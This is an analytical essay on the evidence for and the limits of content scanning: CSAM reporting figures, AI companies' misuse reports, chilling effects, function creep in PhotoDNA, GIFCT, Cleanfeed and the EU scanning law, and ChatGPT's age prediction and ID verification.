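Figures for offenders have similar problems. Holger Münch, the head of the German federal police, said that 75 percent of leads currently identify a suspect, as heise's *Sexual abuse* reported. He also said that his office had passed on 16,000 cases to state authorities from the 205,000 reports of 2024. One case can combine many reports about the same person, so the other 189,000 were not necessarily useless. Only Sweden and Estonia confirmed to the Commission that their conviction figures come solely from NCMEC's reports. Sweden counted 123 convictions in 2022, 95 in 2023 and 14 in 2024, and Estonia counted 18 over the three years. Sweden counts only final judgments, so its 2024 figure will probably rise.

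In September 2026 a parliamentary inquiry from the opposition AfD party, *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum* (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026), asked the German government how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions.

The Commission concluded that scanning appears to contribute significantly to protecting many children. It also said that the data were insufficient to determine whether the scanning was proportionate, but that there were no indications it was disproportionate. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, reads the Commission's report as an admission of failure because it cannot connect the scanning to convictions.

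Breyer is right that a lack of evidence that the scanning is disproportionate doesn't prove it is proportionate. But police forces that never recorded where their cases came from can't show that the reports were useless either. Austria's and Sweden's figures are small, but they represent real children and convictions. Dreyer, who objects to the scanning on legal grounds, accepts that it can find a large number of abuse images.

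Two developments in Europe do little to settle this. Reports about the EU fell by roughly 30 percent in 2024, partly because messaging services adopted end-to-end encryption, which stops the company carrying a message from reading it. The number of identified children fell by only 4 percent, but 86 percent of that total is Germany's all-purpose count, which would barely change if all scanning in Europe stopped. Then the European law lapsed in April 2026. The German police had predicted a drastic fall in reports and found no clear effect, but Meister notes that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had kept scanning without the law.

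### Hackers, fraudsters and propagandists

The evidence from AI companies is mostly case reports about operations they say they disrupted. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how a group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic closed the group's accounts and warned the targets, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded.

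OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers and covert propaganda campaigns. Its February 2026 report on malicious uses of its models describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned with a progress report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

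These reports are good evidence that monitoring detects some serious misuse. A hospital that learns of a break-in from Anthropic, and might otherwise never have noticed it, can change its passwords and look for what the intruder took. The reports are weaker evidence that monitoring prevents misuse, because the companies choose which cases to publish, do not say how many similar operations they missed, and rarely know what a banned user did next. The Takaichi case is an exception, but only because the user came back and in effect told the company what they had done.

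Prevention is even harder to establish for violence. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) reports that a Florida woman was arrested after Claude's safety systems reportedly flagged threats against a sheriff's office, although Anthropic has not confirmed the case. An arrest shows that the police took a threat seriously, but nobody can tell from a log whether the woman would have attacked anyone.

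Planned attacks are rare, which makes precision low and prevention almost impossible to measure. If monitoring stopped a third of the attacks that chatbot users would otherwise commit, a large country might have only a handful fewer each year, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation. Fraud and known abuse images are common enough to count, so a company that wanted to demonstrate a benefit could start there. People will have to decide how much monitoring for planned violence to accept without knowing how much it prevents.

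### What people stop reading and asking

The strongest evidence of a chilling effect comes from studies of what people did after June 2013, when Edward Snowden disclosed how widely the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data. Surveys are weaker evidence because people are bad at predicting how surveillance will affect them and may answer to make a point.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, over 32 months. After Edward Snowden's June 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance, views fell abruptly, by roughly 20 to 30 percent depending on the calculation, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same break. Some of the fall may have had other causes, since news also drives people to read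 about terrorism, but the timing and the comparison articles make surveillance a good explanation.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first released in 2014, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government or embarrass them in front of a friend. In the United States, searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 2 percentage points on Google's index of search interest. In other countries, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell. The effect is much smaller than the one Penney found, but the study covers a far wider range of subjects and places, so it is probably the better guide to what an average person does. People with more reason to worry, such as immigrants or activists,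 may have changed their searches much more than the average.

Neither study is about chatbots, and monitoring could deter chatbot users more or less than the people studied. Snowden revealed surveillance by a government agency whose attention most readers would never attract. A chatbot company usually has a user's account name and a long history of their personal questions, and can report them to the police. But many people seem to think of a chatbot as a service they chose, and may not mind the company's software reading their messages to stop child abuse.

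Recent evidence about chatbot users is self-reported. A DuckDuckGo survey found that a third of AI users, and 56 percent of AI enthusiasts, tell chatbots things they keep from other people (*The AI Privacy Problem*, 2026). The search company offers its own private AI chat, so it has an interest in the result. These users don't seem to be holding back for fear of being monitored. But Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) reports from the same survey that 75 percent of respondents did not know, or were unsure, that law enforcement can subpoena their chats. Their candour may therefore reflect ignorance more than trust, and could shrink quickly after a widely publicised arrest or leak.

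*Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), a qualitative study of people who share a chatbot account, describes how users behave when they know someone may be reading. Participants avoided subjects, toned down intimate questions and wrote more formally, and one remark in the study is "I feel less free". Some worried more about close friends and siblings than about strangers they had bought a shared account with. If that holds more widely, an anonymous reviewer at OpenAI may inhibit people less than a sibling would, at least while they believe that what the reviewer sees can't reach their family, their employer or the police.

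Penney could do his study because Wikipedia publishes how often people read each article. OpenAI could run a similar study on its own data by comparing how often users raised sensitive subjects before and after its August 2025 post about human review and police referrals. It could use counts of topics instead of individual conversations. If questions about depression or domestic violence fell and questions about cooking did not, that would be evidence of deterrence, based on the measured behaviour of the users whom the monitoring affects.

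A company would have trouble distinguishing the loss of lawful questions from the deterrence it hopes for. If someone planning an attack decides not to ask ChatGPT about it, or a student drops a question about extremism for fear of being misunderstood, the company receives no question in either case. The student's case is probably more common. Almost everyone who reads about car bombs on Wikipedia has no intention of building one, so nearly all the reading that stopped in 2013 was probably lawful. The few who did intend harm had the most reason to keep looking elsewhere.

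## Did earlier content-scanning tools keep to their purpose?

Companies have monitored chatbots for only a few years, too short a time to show whether they will keep the monitoring to its stated purposes. Three older measures, all first aimed at child sexual abuse, have a longer record. BT, the British telecoms company, began filtering web pages in 2004. Microsoft announced a tool for matching photographs in 2009. The European Union has had a special law on scanning private messages since 2021, with one gap. How these measures were later used depended less on the technology than on who could change what it scanned for.

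### PhotoDNA and known images

An ordinary hash is easy to evade. *PhotoDNA*, by the international child-protection charity ICMEC, explains that resizing a picture or saving it in another format gives it a completely new hash, although it looks the same to a viewer. Microsoft's researchers created the PhotoDNA technology to solve this problem, and Hany Farid, then a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, developed it further. Microsoft donated it to the American clearinghouse NCMEC, and the two organizations presented it jointly (Microsoft, 2009).

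PhotoDNA converts a picture to greyscale, divides it into a grid and calculates a number for each square. These numbers form the hash. Small edits to the picture change the numbers only slightly, so the software can look for hashes that are close to one on the list as well as identical ones.

PhotoDNA has to process every photograph to calculate its hash, although Microsoft has written that it "doesn't look at images or scan photos". The process reveals very little about pictures that don't match, and Microsoft points out that the software cannot recognise a face or an object. In 2021 the computer scientist Anish Athalye trained a neural network that recovered blurry versions of some originals from their hashes, despite Microsoft's claim that nobody can turn a hash back into a picture. A leaked list of hashes may therefore be more harmful than it sounds.

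Known child abuse images suited this technique unusually well. Possessing them is a crime in most countries, so a match means much the same thing whoever has the picture and whatever they say about it. People have also looked at each picture before the software searches for it. At the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online, assessors grade every image by eye and a separate team checks their work, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. NCMEC drew its list for PhotoDNA from what Microsoft calls the "worst of the worst". Almost nobody argues for keeping such pictures online, so companies, police and civil-liberties groups that disagree about most other content could agree about this list.

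All of these protections come from the list and the people who maintain it, since PhotoDNA would find copies of a political cartoon just as well. Outsiders have also had little chance to check how well the software works. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* notes that organisations using it carried out most of the studies and did not publish them.

The technique has since spread to other kinds of pictures, sometimes with little controversy. StopNCII, a British service started in 2021, uses hash matching against intimate pictures shared without consent. An adult who appears in such a picture hashes it on their own device, and only the hash goes to the participating companies. This widens the technique's purpose, but the person the picture could hurt decides whether to add it to the list.

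### The terrorism database

Farid himself wanted to use hashing against extremism. In June 2016 he and the Counter Extremism Project, an American advocacy group, presented a tool for finding copies of extremist images and videos. That December, under pressure from European governments to remove such material faster, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes. Each company could add hashes of "the most extreme and egregious terrorist images and videos" it had removed, and the others could then look for copies on their own services. In 2017 the four founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which later became a separate organisation and now runs the database.

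The Christchurch attack of March 2019 shows why technology companies wanted a shared database of hashes. A gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of them before anyone could see them. People kept editing the video to get past the filters, and Facebook shared hashes of more than 800 visibly different versions through the database. A small video site could not have found those versions by itself, and few people would want it to wait for its moderators to watch each one before removing it.

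Identifying terrorist content takes much more judgement than identifying known child abuse images. Suppose a supporter of Islamic State posts thirty seconds of an execution, a television station broadcasts the same thirty seconds, and a human-rights group saves them as evidence of a war crime. All three clips have the same hash, because a hash describes only the footage, not why someone posted it.

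Governments also disagree about who is a terrorist. The companies first dealt with this by concentrating on groups on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list. This let them cite an outside authority, but the list consisted largely of groups linked to al-Qaeda, Islamic State and the Taliban, and the Christchurch gunman belonged to none of them. After the attack, GIFCT began to include footage that attackers film themselves, whatever their ideology. It then studied more categories in a paper that VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database* (2023) reproduces, and added attackers' manifestos and publications carrying a group's branding. GIFCT's reasons were that terrorist activity online was changing and that it wanted more varied members.

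GIFCT's original list was narrow, but it mostly left out white supremacists, which many critics thought unfair to Muslims. This makes it hard to argue that a narrow purpose is always safer, though correcting the bias gave GIFCT and its members more discretion.

Critics also object to how the database works. In 2020 Svea Windwehr and Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, pointed out that 72 percent of its contents were in the category "glorification of terrorist acts", one of its least clearly defined categories. The legal scholar evelyn douek called such arrangements between companies "content cartels" the same year. If one company mislabels a video, the others may remove it too, without the person who posted it learning that the removals share a cause. Human Rights Watch, also in 2020, found that 11 percent of the social media posts it had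 cited as evidence in its reports were no longer online. The people who posted them may have deleted some, and the figure doesn't show how many removals involved shared hashes, but it does show that such evidence is easily lost.

GIFCT replies that a match is not an instruction to delete. Each member applies its own rules and may leave a video up. GIFCT (2024) describes workshops to get more members to label hashes and give feedback on them, and better tools for analysing what the database contains. GIFCT's annual report (2025) covers the database's composition and categories. According to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT also worked with START, an American terrorism research consortium, on recommendations to improve transparency and accuracy, which it planned to carry out during 2025. GIFCT's *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts* calls for guardrails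 and consultation with human-rights groups on sharing more kinds of information.

Companies do make their own decisions about matches, but that probably matters least where mistakes are most likely. Facebook can pay people to review a match. A company with three moderators will be tempted to delete every match, since checking costs more than an occasional wrong removal. Labels and feedback help with this by letting member companies correct one another, but someone whose documentary footage was removed can't use them. GIFCT could let independent researchers inspect a sample of the material behind the hashes, which would be far harder with child abuse images because the law restricts who may view them.

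Under pressure from governments, companies agreed among themselves to extend scanning from child abuse material to terrorist content. No legislature voted on the change, and the civil-society groups that objected won better reporting but couldn't stop it. GIFCT's membership is still growing, and its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists a record seven new members, including TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic. Joining gives Anthropic access to GIFCT's tools, but it doesn't show that the company compares Claude conversations with the database.

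Some boundaries held. The companies put terrorist hashes in a new database and left the child abuse lists alone, so police who receive a report from NCMEC don't have to wonder whether it concerns a propaganda video. GIFCT's published categories still concern terrorism and violent extremism, and it hasn't extended them to ordinary crime or false news. Separate databases are useful even to people who distrust GIFCT, because disputes over what counts as glorifying terrorism don't weaken the agreement about child abuse.

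### Cleanfeed

BT's web filter, usually known as Cleanfeed, began blocking child abuse pages in June 2004, using a list of addresses from the IWF. Equipment in BT's network first checked which server a customer was trying to reach. If that server held a page on the list, the request went to a second machine, which compared the full address with the list and returned an error if it matched. BT could therefore block one page without blocking everything else on the same server, and most traffic never reached the second machine.

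BT built Cleanfeed voluntarily, and other providers introduced their own filters. In 2006 the British government said it expected all consumer broadband providers to block the IWF's list by the end of 2007, so blocking was becoming a national standard even though no law required it.

Even this list once included a disputed page. In December 2008 the IWF added a Wikipedia page showing the cover of a 1976 album by the German rock band Scorpions, which had a photograph of a naked girl. Several internet providers began sending their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few filtering machines, so thousands of people appeared to share the same few addresses. Wikipedia could not block one vandal without blocking everyone else at the same address, and many people in Britain could not edit the site. The IWF removed the page from its list after four days, citing how long the image had existed and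 how widely available it was.

A dispute about films led to the larger change. Newzbin was a members' site that indexed pirated films and other files. In 2010 the High Court in London found the company behind it liable for copyright infringement. The company collapsed, and a copy of the site, Newzbin2, soon appeared, run by people outside the court's practical reach. Six Hollywood studios then asked the court to order BT to block Newzbin2 with Cleanfeed. They did not accuse BT of piracy, but relied on a section of British copyright law that lets the court issue an order against an internet provider that knows someone is using its service to infringe copyright.

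In *Twentieth Century Fox v British Telecommunications* (2011), Mr Justice Arnold ordered BT to block a named site. One of BT's arguments was that European law barred courts from requiring providers to monitor their networks generally. Arnold answered that blocking one site automatically, without inspecting customers' data in detail, was not general monitoring. He also noted that BT already had the technology and used it for a different purpose. BT accepted that the block was feasible and estimated that it would cost about £5,000, plus £100 for each later update.

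BT paid for Cleanfeed in 2004 to keep people away from child abuse images, but seven years later the system weakened its case against the order protecting Hollywood's copyrights. A court has to ask whether an order is proportionate, and it is hard to call an order burdensome when the equipment is already running. A statute and an earlier judgment also supported the studios' case, so Cleanfeed alone doesn't explain the order, and courts later made similar orders against other providers.

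Newzbin2 is a doubtful example of function creep under Koops's definition, which requires the change to be imperceptible. BT opposed the change in open court, and a judge published his reasons. But BT's customers were not parties to the case, and the order didn't require every later decision to go back to the judge. The studios could notify BT of further addresses whose only or main purpose was to give access to Newzbin2, and BT had to block those too. This was a sensible response to a site that could change addresses quickly, but it gave private companies some control over what was blocked.

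The studios had presented the case as a test, and other orders quickly followed. In 2012 the High Court ordered providers to block The Pirate Bay, and it later ordered blocks on many more sites that infringed copyright. In 2014 Arnold extended blocking to trade marks, ordering the five largest providers to block websites that sold counterfeit Cartier and Montblanc goods. Parliament had passed a blocking rule for copyright but not for trade marks, so he relied on the court's general power to grant injunctions. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2016.

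Cost has somewhat limited the blocking of websites. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled in the Cartier case that the trade mark owners, not the internet providers, had to pay for carrying out the block. A company that wants a site blocked must now persuade a judge and pay the cost, which discourages trivial requests better than a promise of restraint would.

The expansion was also limited to blocking more kinds of page, and Cleanfeed did not become a record of what people read. The IWF did not add pirate sites to its own list, and the studios obtained a block on Newzbin2 but not the names of BT customers who had visited it. A court could obtain much more from a chatbot company's safety log, because the log already contains users' names and conversations.

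### Europe's temporary permission

The European Union's scanning law also began by permitting something companies were already doing. Until December 2020, email and messaging services that scanned for child abuse had to follow only the EU's general data protection rules. A change in telecoms law then brought them under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. In July 2021 the EU passed a temporary exception so that scanning could continue while it worked on a permanent law.

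The exception was to last three years. According to an Italian statement in a Council of the EU document, legislators set a time limit because they worried about how invasive the scanning was. In early 2024 the permanent law was still unfinished, and negotiators agreed to extend the exception until 3 April 2026, according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe. In December 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked for two more years.

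On 11 March 2026 the European Parliament voted by 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, to extend the exception only until August 2027 and, this time, to narrow it sharply. According to the Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*, companies could look only for images already identified or flagged, and only in the messages of people whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected of a connection with such material.

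The Council, which represents the member states' governments, would discuss how long the exception should last but not what it covered. Most governments thought Parliament's version would make the measure ineffective, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). They had a point, because scanning cannot produce the first clue if police must already suspect someone before a company may look. Up to 80 percent of child abuse investigations start with companies' reports, according to EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse*. Parliament, though, objected to the law precisely because it allowed searches of people whom nobody suspected. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, blames the Commission for leaving less than four months to negotiate and the Council for refusing every safeguard in *Did the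 EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026).

On 26 March, Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's record. The exception expired after 3 April. An expiry date is perhaps the simplest way to keep a temporary power from becoming permanent, and this one took effect as written. But most platforms kept scanning, in what Dreyer describes as a legal grey area that exposed them to serious liability. The law had allowed platforms to scan but was not the reason they did, so its expiry did not stop the scanning.

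The exception returned within four months. An expired law cannot be extended, so the governments proposed the whole text again as a new one, as the Council of the EU (2026) explained. Parliament considered it at second reading, where the Council's text passes unless an absolute majority of all members, 360 votes, rejects or changes it. An absent member therefore in effect supports the text. Parliament voted on 9 July, just before the summer break. CADE's *European Parliament supports narrower ePrivacy derogation for detecting child sexual abuse* (2026) reports 314 votes for rejection, 276 against and 17 abstentions. Although more members voted to reject the law than to keep it, it survived because the votes for rejection fell short of 360.

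EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) lists narrower proposals that failed in the same way. A proposal to limit scans to specific suspects won 322 votes, a ban on searching for unknown images won 345, and a ban on searching for grooming won 346, which was 14 short. Dreyer considers the procedure formally valid but unusual, and thinks the hurry damaged the quality of the decision. That seems right, since Parliament had refused the extension in March under ordinary rules, and the main change by July was the number of votes needed to refuse it.

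Members did reach 360 votes on encryption. The table compares the original exception, what Parliament asked for in March and what became law in July.

| Content | Law of 2021 | Parliament's position in March 2026 | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known abuse images | Any user | Only suspects whom a judicial authority has identified | Any user |
| New abuse images | Any user | Only the same suspects, and only if someone has flagged the image | Any user |
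| Text that suggests grooming | Any user | Not allowed | Any user |
| End-to-end encrypted messages | No express exclusion | Excluded | Excluded |
| Audio | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) has a broad exclusion for messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" include messages still on the sender's phone, so the regulation's exception does not cover client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's own device before encryption. Apple had planned this kind of scanning for iPhones in 2021. The governments accepted the change on 23 July, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining. France agreed reluctantly, and its statement in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated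 by CM 3755/26* (2026) calls the wording "very broad".

The new law applies from 31 July 2026 until 3 April 2028. Scanning remains voluntary, and companies may scan only to find, report and remove child sexual abuse. Software that reads text may look for patterns that suggest abuse but must not be able to work out what a conversation is about. This requirement is odd for grooming, because the signs are often in what people are talking about. A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. Companies may store the data from a suspected case for at most 12 months, and they may use it to answer police requests only if the requests concern child sexual abuse offences.

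For data kept under the exception, the last rule closes the route by which Singapore's police first gained access to contact-tracing data, although other legal duties to preserve data still apply. In five years, legislators have extended the exception once and revived it once without adding terrorism, drugs or copyright to the permitted purposes. They have mainly expanded how long it lasts, from three years to a planned end almost seven years after it began. The protection for encrypted messages makes the exception narrower than it was in 2021.

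The exception also gives companies less legal certainty than they might assume. It lifts the ePrivacy Directive's ban on scanning, but companies must still find a legal ground for scanning under general data protection law. EDRi doubts that such a ground exists for scanning everyone, and reports that the German government for this reason advised German providers not to scan.

### The permanent law

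The Commission's 2022 proposal for a permanent law went much further. Authorities could have ordered services to scan messages, including encrypted ones. Parliament rejected the scanning of encrypted content in 2023, and the governments did the same after years of argument. Their November 2025 position also dropped compulsory scanning orders, as eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* describes. The largest expansion anyone formally proposed has so far failed, mostly because people could see it and organise against it.

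Parliament and the governments still disagree. Parliament wants compulsory scanning, but only of particular suspects, with a judge's approval and for known material. The governments want to leave the choice to companies, which could then scan everyone. A German diplomatic cable of 18 November, summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control (2026)*, shows that at least nine countries back searches for known images, new images and grooming, while some others would accept searches for known images only. Users whose messages a company scans have no more choice under a voluntary system than under a compulsory one.

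A round of talks in September settled only the tasks of a planned EU centre against child abuse. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, reports that the Council did not want fewer abuse images to be found than voluntary scanning finds now. That is understandable, since every image may point to a child, but it makes the number found under a temporary exception the minimum for a permanent law. Searching only suspects would almost certainly find fewer images, so a limit that legislators might have chosen in 2021 now looks like a loss. Koops calls this a ratchet effect, and it occurred here without any change in the system's purpose.

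By late November the Irish government, which was chairing the Council, was considering approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups instead of its negotiators, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). The government denied having contacted those leaders. Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers then urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026).

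Even the protection for encryption is now uncertain. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that a document leaked on 1 December indicates the Irish presidency has proposed removing the explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could open the way to client-side scanning. Removing the protection would not require companies to scan phones, but it would leave the choice to them, whereas the temporary law rules it out.

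Negotiators hope to finish on 8 December 2026. If they fail, the temporary law, including its protection for encrypted messages, stays in force until April 2028.

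## Does protecting minors require profiling every user?

The European Parliament wanted companies to search only the messages of people whom a judicial authority suspected. A company that wants to know which of its users are children can't limit its checks this way, because it has to assess the adults too in order to rule them out.

The least intrusive check is to ask users their age, but the teenagers who most want adult access can get around it by entering an earlier year of birth. OpenAI's solution is age prediction, which estimates from behaviour and account data whether a user is a minor. The company announced this approach in September 2025 and began introducing it on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026.

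### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) names four signals: how long an account has existed, the times of day when it is usually active, usage patterns over time, and the age the user gave. A model combines them into an age estimate. Each signal is weak evidence alone. For example, an account that is inactive during school hours could belong to a pupil or a teacher.

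The current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the "general topics" people talk about. OpenAI may have added topics after January, or they may always have been part of "usage patterns". Either way, the age estimate now depends partly on what people write. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and switches it on automatically* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter item, says OpenAI uses more than 2,000 signals and calls this minimally invasive.

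If the model estimates that a user is probably under 18, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, sexual or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme dieting. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT treats the user as a minor. Since August, OpenAI has placed these accounts in a teen version that also has study tools and break reminders, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

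Because the age estimate can change, OpenAI may move someone to the teenage version after months on the adult one, even if they gave an adult date of birth at sign-up. They keep their account and receive an email inviting them to prove their age through Persona, an identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID, or both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. After that, OpenAI stops predicting the person's age.

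Some users can end the profiling by showing Persona their face or passport. According to the help page, the option to verify doesn't appear for accounts that ChatGPT already considers adult, so adults whom the model has judged correctly apparently can't end it this way. They can email OpenAI to object.

### How often the estimate is wrong

OpenAI's announcements give no error rate for ChatGPT's age detection. The Decoder, citing a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, says the system misclassified minors as adults in about 12 percent of cases. There is no comparable figure for adults misclassified as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were stuck in the teenage version and thought that proving their age would invade their privacy.

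Even a modest error rate affects many people. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, 10 percent of them belong to minors, and the model misclassifies 5 percent of the adults as minors. Then 4.5 million adults must verify their age or accept restrictions. If the model also misses 12 percent of the minors, it finds 8.8 million of them and leaves 1.2 million in the adult version. About a third of the accounts in the teenage version would belong to adults.

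That is far better precision than a search for planned violence can achieve, because minors are common. But ChatGPT is much larger than the service in the example. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by the American child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, puts it at over 1 billion weekly users, so the same assumptions would give 45 million adults misjudged as minors.

Repeated assessment increases the number of adults wrongly classified as minors. If the model misclassified another 0.5 percent of the remaining adults each month, it would have misclassified nearly 6 percent of all adults after a year. In practice, it would probably misclassify the same people repeatedly, which would lower the total. But it could also misclassify an adult it had previously classified correctly, for example after that person starts helping a child with homework.

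Common Sense Media also tested whether the system detects teenagers who lie about their age. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and entered about 1,000 prompts over seven days, during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and some said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but the system didn't move any of the accounts to the teenage version.

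A week of testing on a few accounts can't establish an error rate, and the system may need a longer history before it acts. The result is still bad for OpenAI, because the argument for assessing everybody's behaviour is that it finds children whom a simple question about age would miss, and the system missed children who had answered that question.

### What else the estimate decides

From the start, OpenAI also planned to use age prediction to allow adults content that it withheld from minors. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), the September post that announced the system, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to "treat our adult users like adults", which included flirtatious conversation for those who asked for it. A month later, OpenAI said it would allow erotica, a decision that Altman defended against critics (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral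 police of the world’*, 2025). The company would have relied on age checks to keep minors out. It shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

This was hardly function creep in Koops's sense, because Altman had described both uses before the system existed. But using it for both would have made mistakes more serious, because a 15-year-old misclassified as an adult would have had access to sexual content as well as the ordinary chatbot.

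Advertising is a better candidate for function creep. OpenAI's January post didn't mention it, but the help page now says that accounts judged to be under 18 will see no ads. This is good for teenagers, but it means that OpenAI can earn advertising money only from accounts it judges to belong to adults. That gives the company a reason to treat users of uncertain age as adults, although it has promised to treat them as minors. Nothing suggests that it has broken this promise. Common Sense Media points out that the promise of no ads appears in help articles but not in OpenAI's legal documents, and that teenagers on adult accounts can receive ads.

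The age estimate can also affect how OpenAI responds to a crisis. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police. But Altman wrote in his post that if a minor had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to reach their parents and, failing that, contact the authorities if harm was imminent. Under these stated policies, an adult whom the model takes for a 16-year-old loses some of the privacy that OpenAI gives other adults.

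### Handing over a face or an ID

Adults who contest the estimate have to hand over something more sensitive than their chat habits, such as a photo of their government ID. A breach involving the chat platform Discord shows the risk. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (October 2025) reported that an attacker had broken into the systems of 5CA, a customer-service contractor, hoping to extort a ransom from Discord. The breach may have exposed government ID photos of about 70,000 users. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million such photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*.

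5CA had the photos because it used them to review appeals about age. Many of the people affected had presumably been trying to prove that the platform was wrong about their age, as OpenAI now tells misjudged adults to do. Every adult a model misjudges has a reason to upload an ID, so a more accurate model would also mean fewer documents that could be stolen.

In February 2026, three security researchers found readable source code for Persona's web interface on an open test server. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) counts 2,456 files, which described 269 possible checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news that linked a person to terrorism or espionage. The researchers also found a server, running since November 2023, with "openai-watchlistdb" in its address. One of them suggested that ChatGPT users were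 being added to a watchlist they had never heard of.

Persona disputed much of this. Its director of security, Harris (2026), wrote in *Post-incident review* that the files contained no customer data and that browsers already download the same code in a less readable form. Harris admitted that Persona had no clear policy on publishing such files from test servers. In emails published by vmfunc (2026) in *the watchers, pt. 2*, Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, wrote that the OpenAI server compares only a name, birth date and country with public sanctions and warning lists, stores nothing, and has no code for processing faces. He also wrote that Persona sends no data it handles for OpenAI to FinCEN, the US agency that collects reports of suspicious financial activity. The researcher found much of this plausible but noted that outsiders couldn't verify it.

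The code shows how close an age check is to a background check, but none of this shows that Persona has used a ChatGPT age check for another purpose. Song says that Persona's customers choose which checks to run and how long to keep the results, within limits that Persona sets, and that Persona's compliance staff must approve many of the sensitive checks. That approval offers some protection, but it comes from the company that sells the checks rather than from a court or regulator. Persona also handles identity checks for Claude and for OpenAI's Daybreak programme, so a single supplier may see the documents of people who use competing chatbots.

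Discord ended its trial of Persona after less than a month. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that both companies told Fortune the trial had ended before the files came to light. Discord had said that its suppliers deleted IDs "in most cases, immediately after age confirmation", but an archived help page told British users in the trial that Persona would store their information for up to seven days. Song said that Persona had deleted the information at once, but users deciding whether to upload a passport had no way to tell which account was true.

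### What other methods reveal

Song has offered a sensible standard for age checks. Biometric Update reported him saying that if Persona must briefly know who someone is, then ideally it "should NOT know what you're doing". Likewise, a chatbot company that knows what a person is doing should not learn who they are. The table compares the main methods by what each party learns.

| Method | What the chatbot company learns | What others learn | Main weakness |
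|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The age the user types | Nothing | Teenagers can lie |
| Parental controls | Which accounts belong to one family | Parents may receive alerts, but can't read chats on ChatGPT | Both sides must opt in |
| Age signal from a device or app store | An age range | The device maker or store knows the user's age and may learn which apps ask for it | It is only as good as the age someone entered, and families share devices |
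| Behavioural prediction | An estimated age for every account, based on how people use it | Nothing, unless the user contests it | It misjudges adults and misses minors |
| Face estimate | An age or a yes-or-no answer | A supplier sees the face, unless the scan stays on the user's device | It is unreliable for people close to 18 |
| ID check | A date of birth, in ChatGPT's case | The supplier sees a name, a photo and a document | Thieves can steal stored documents, and some adults have none |
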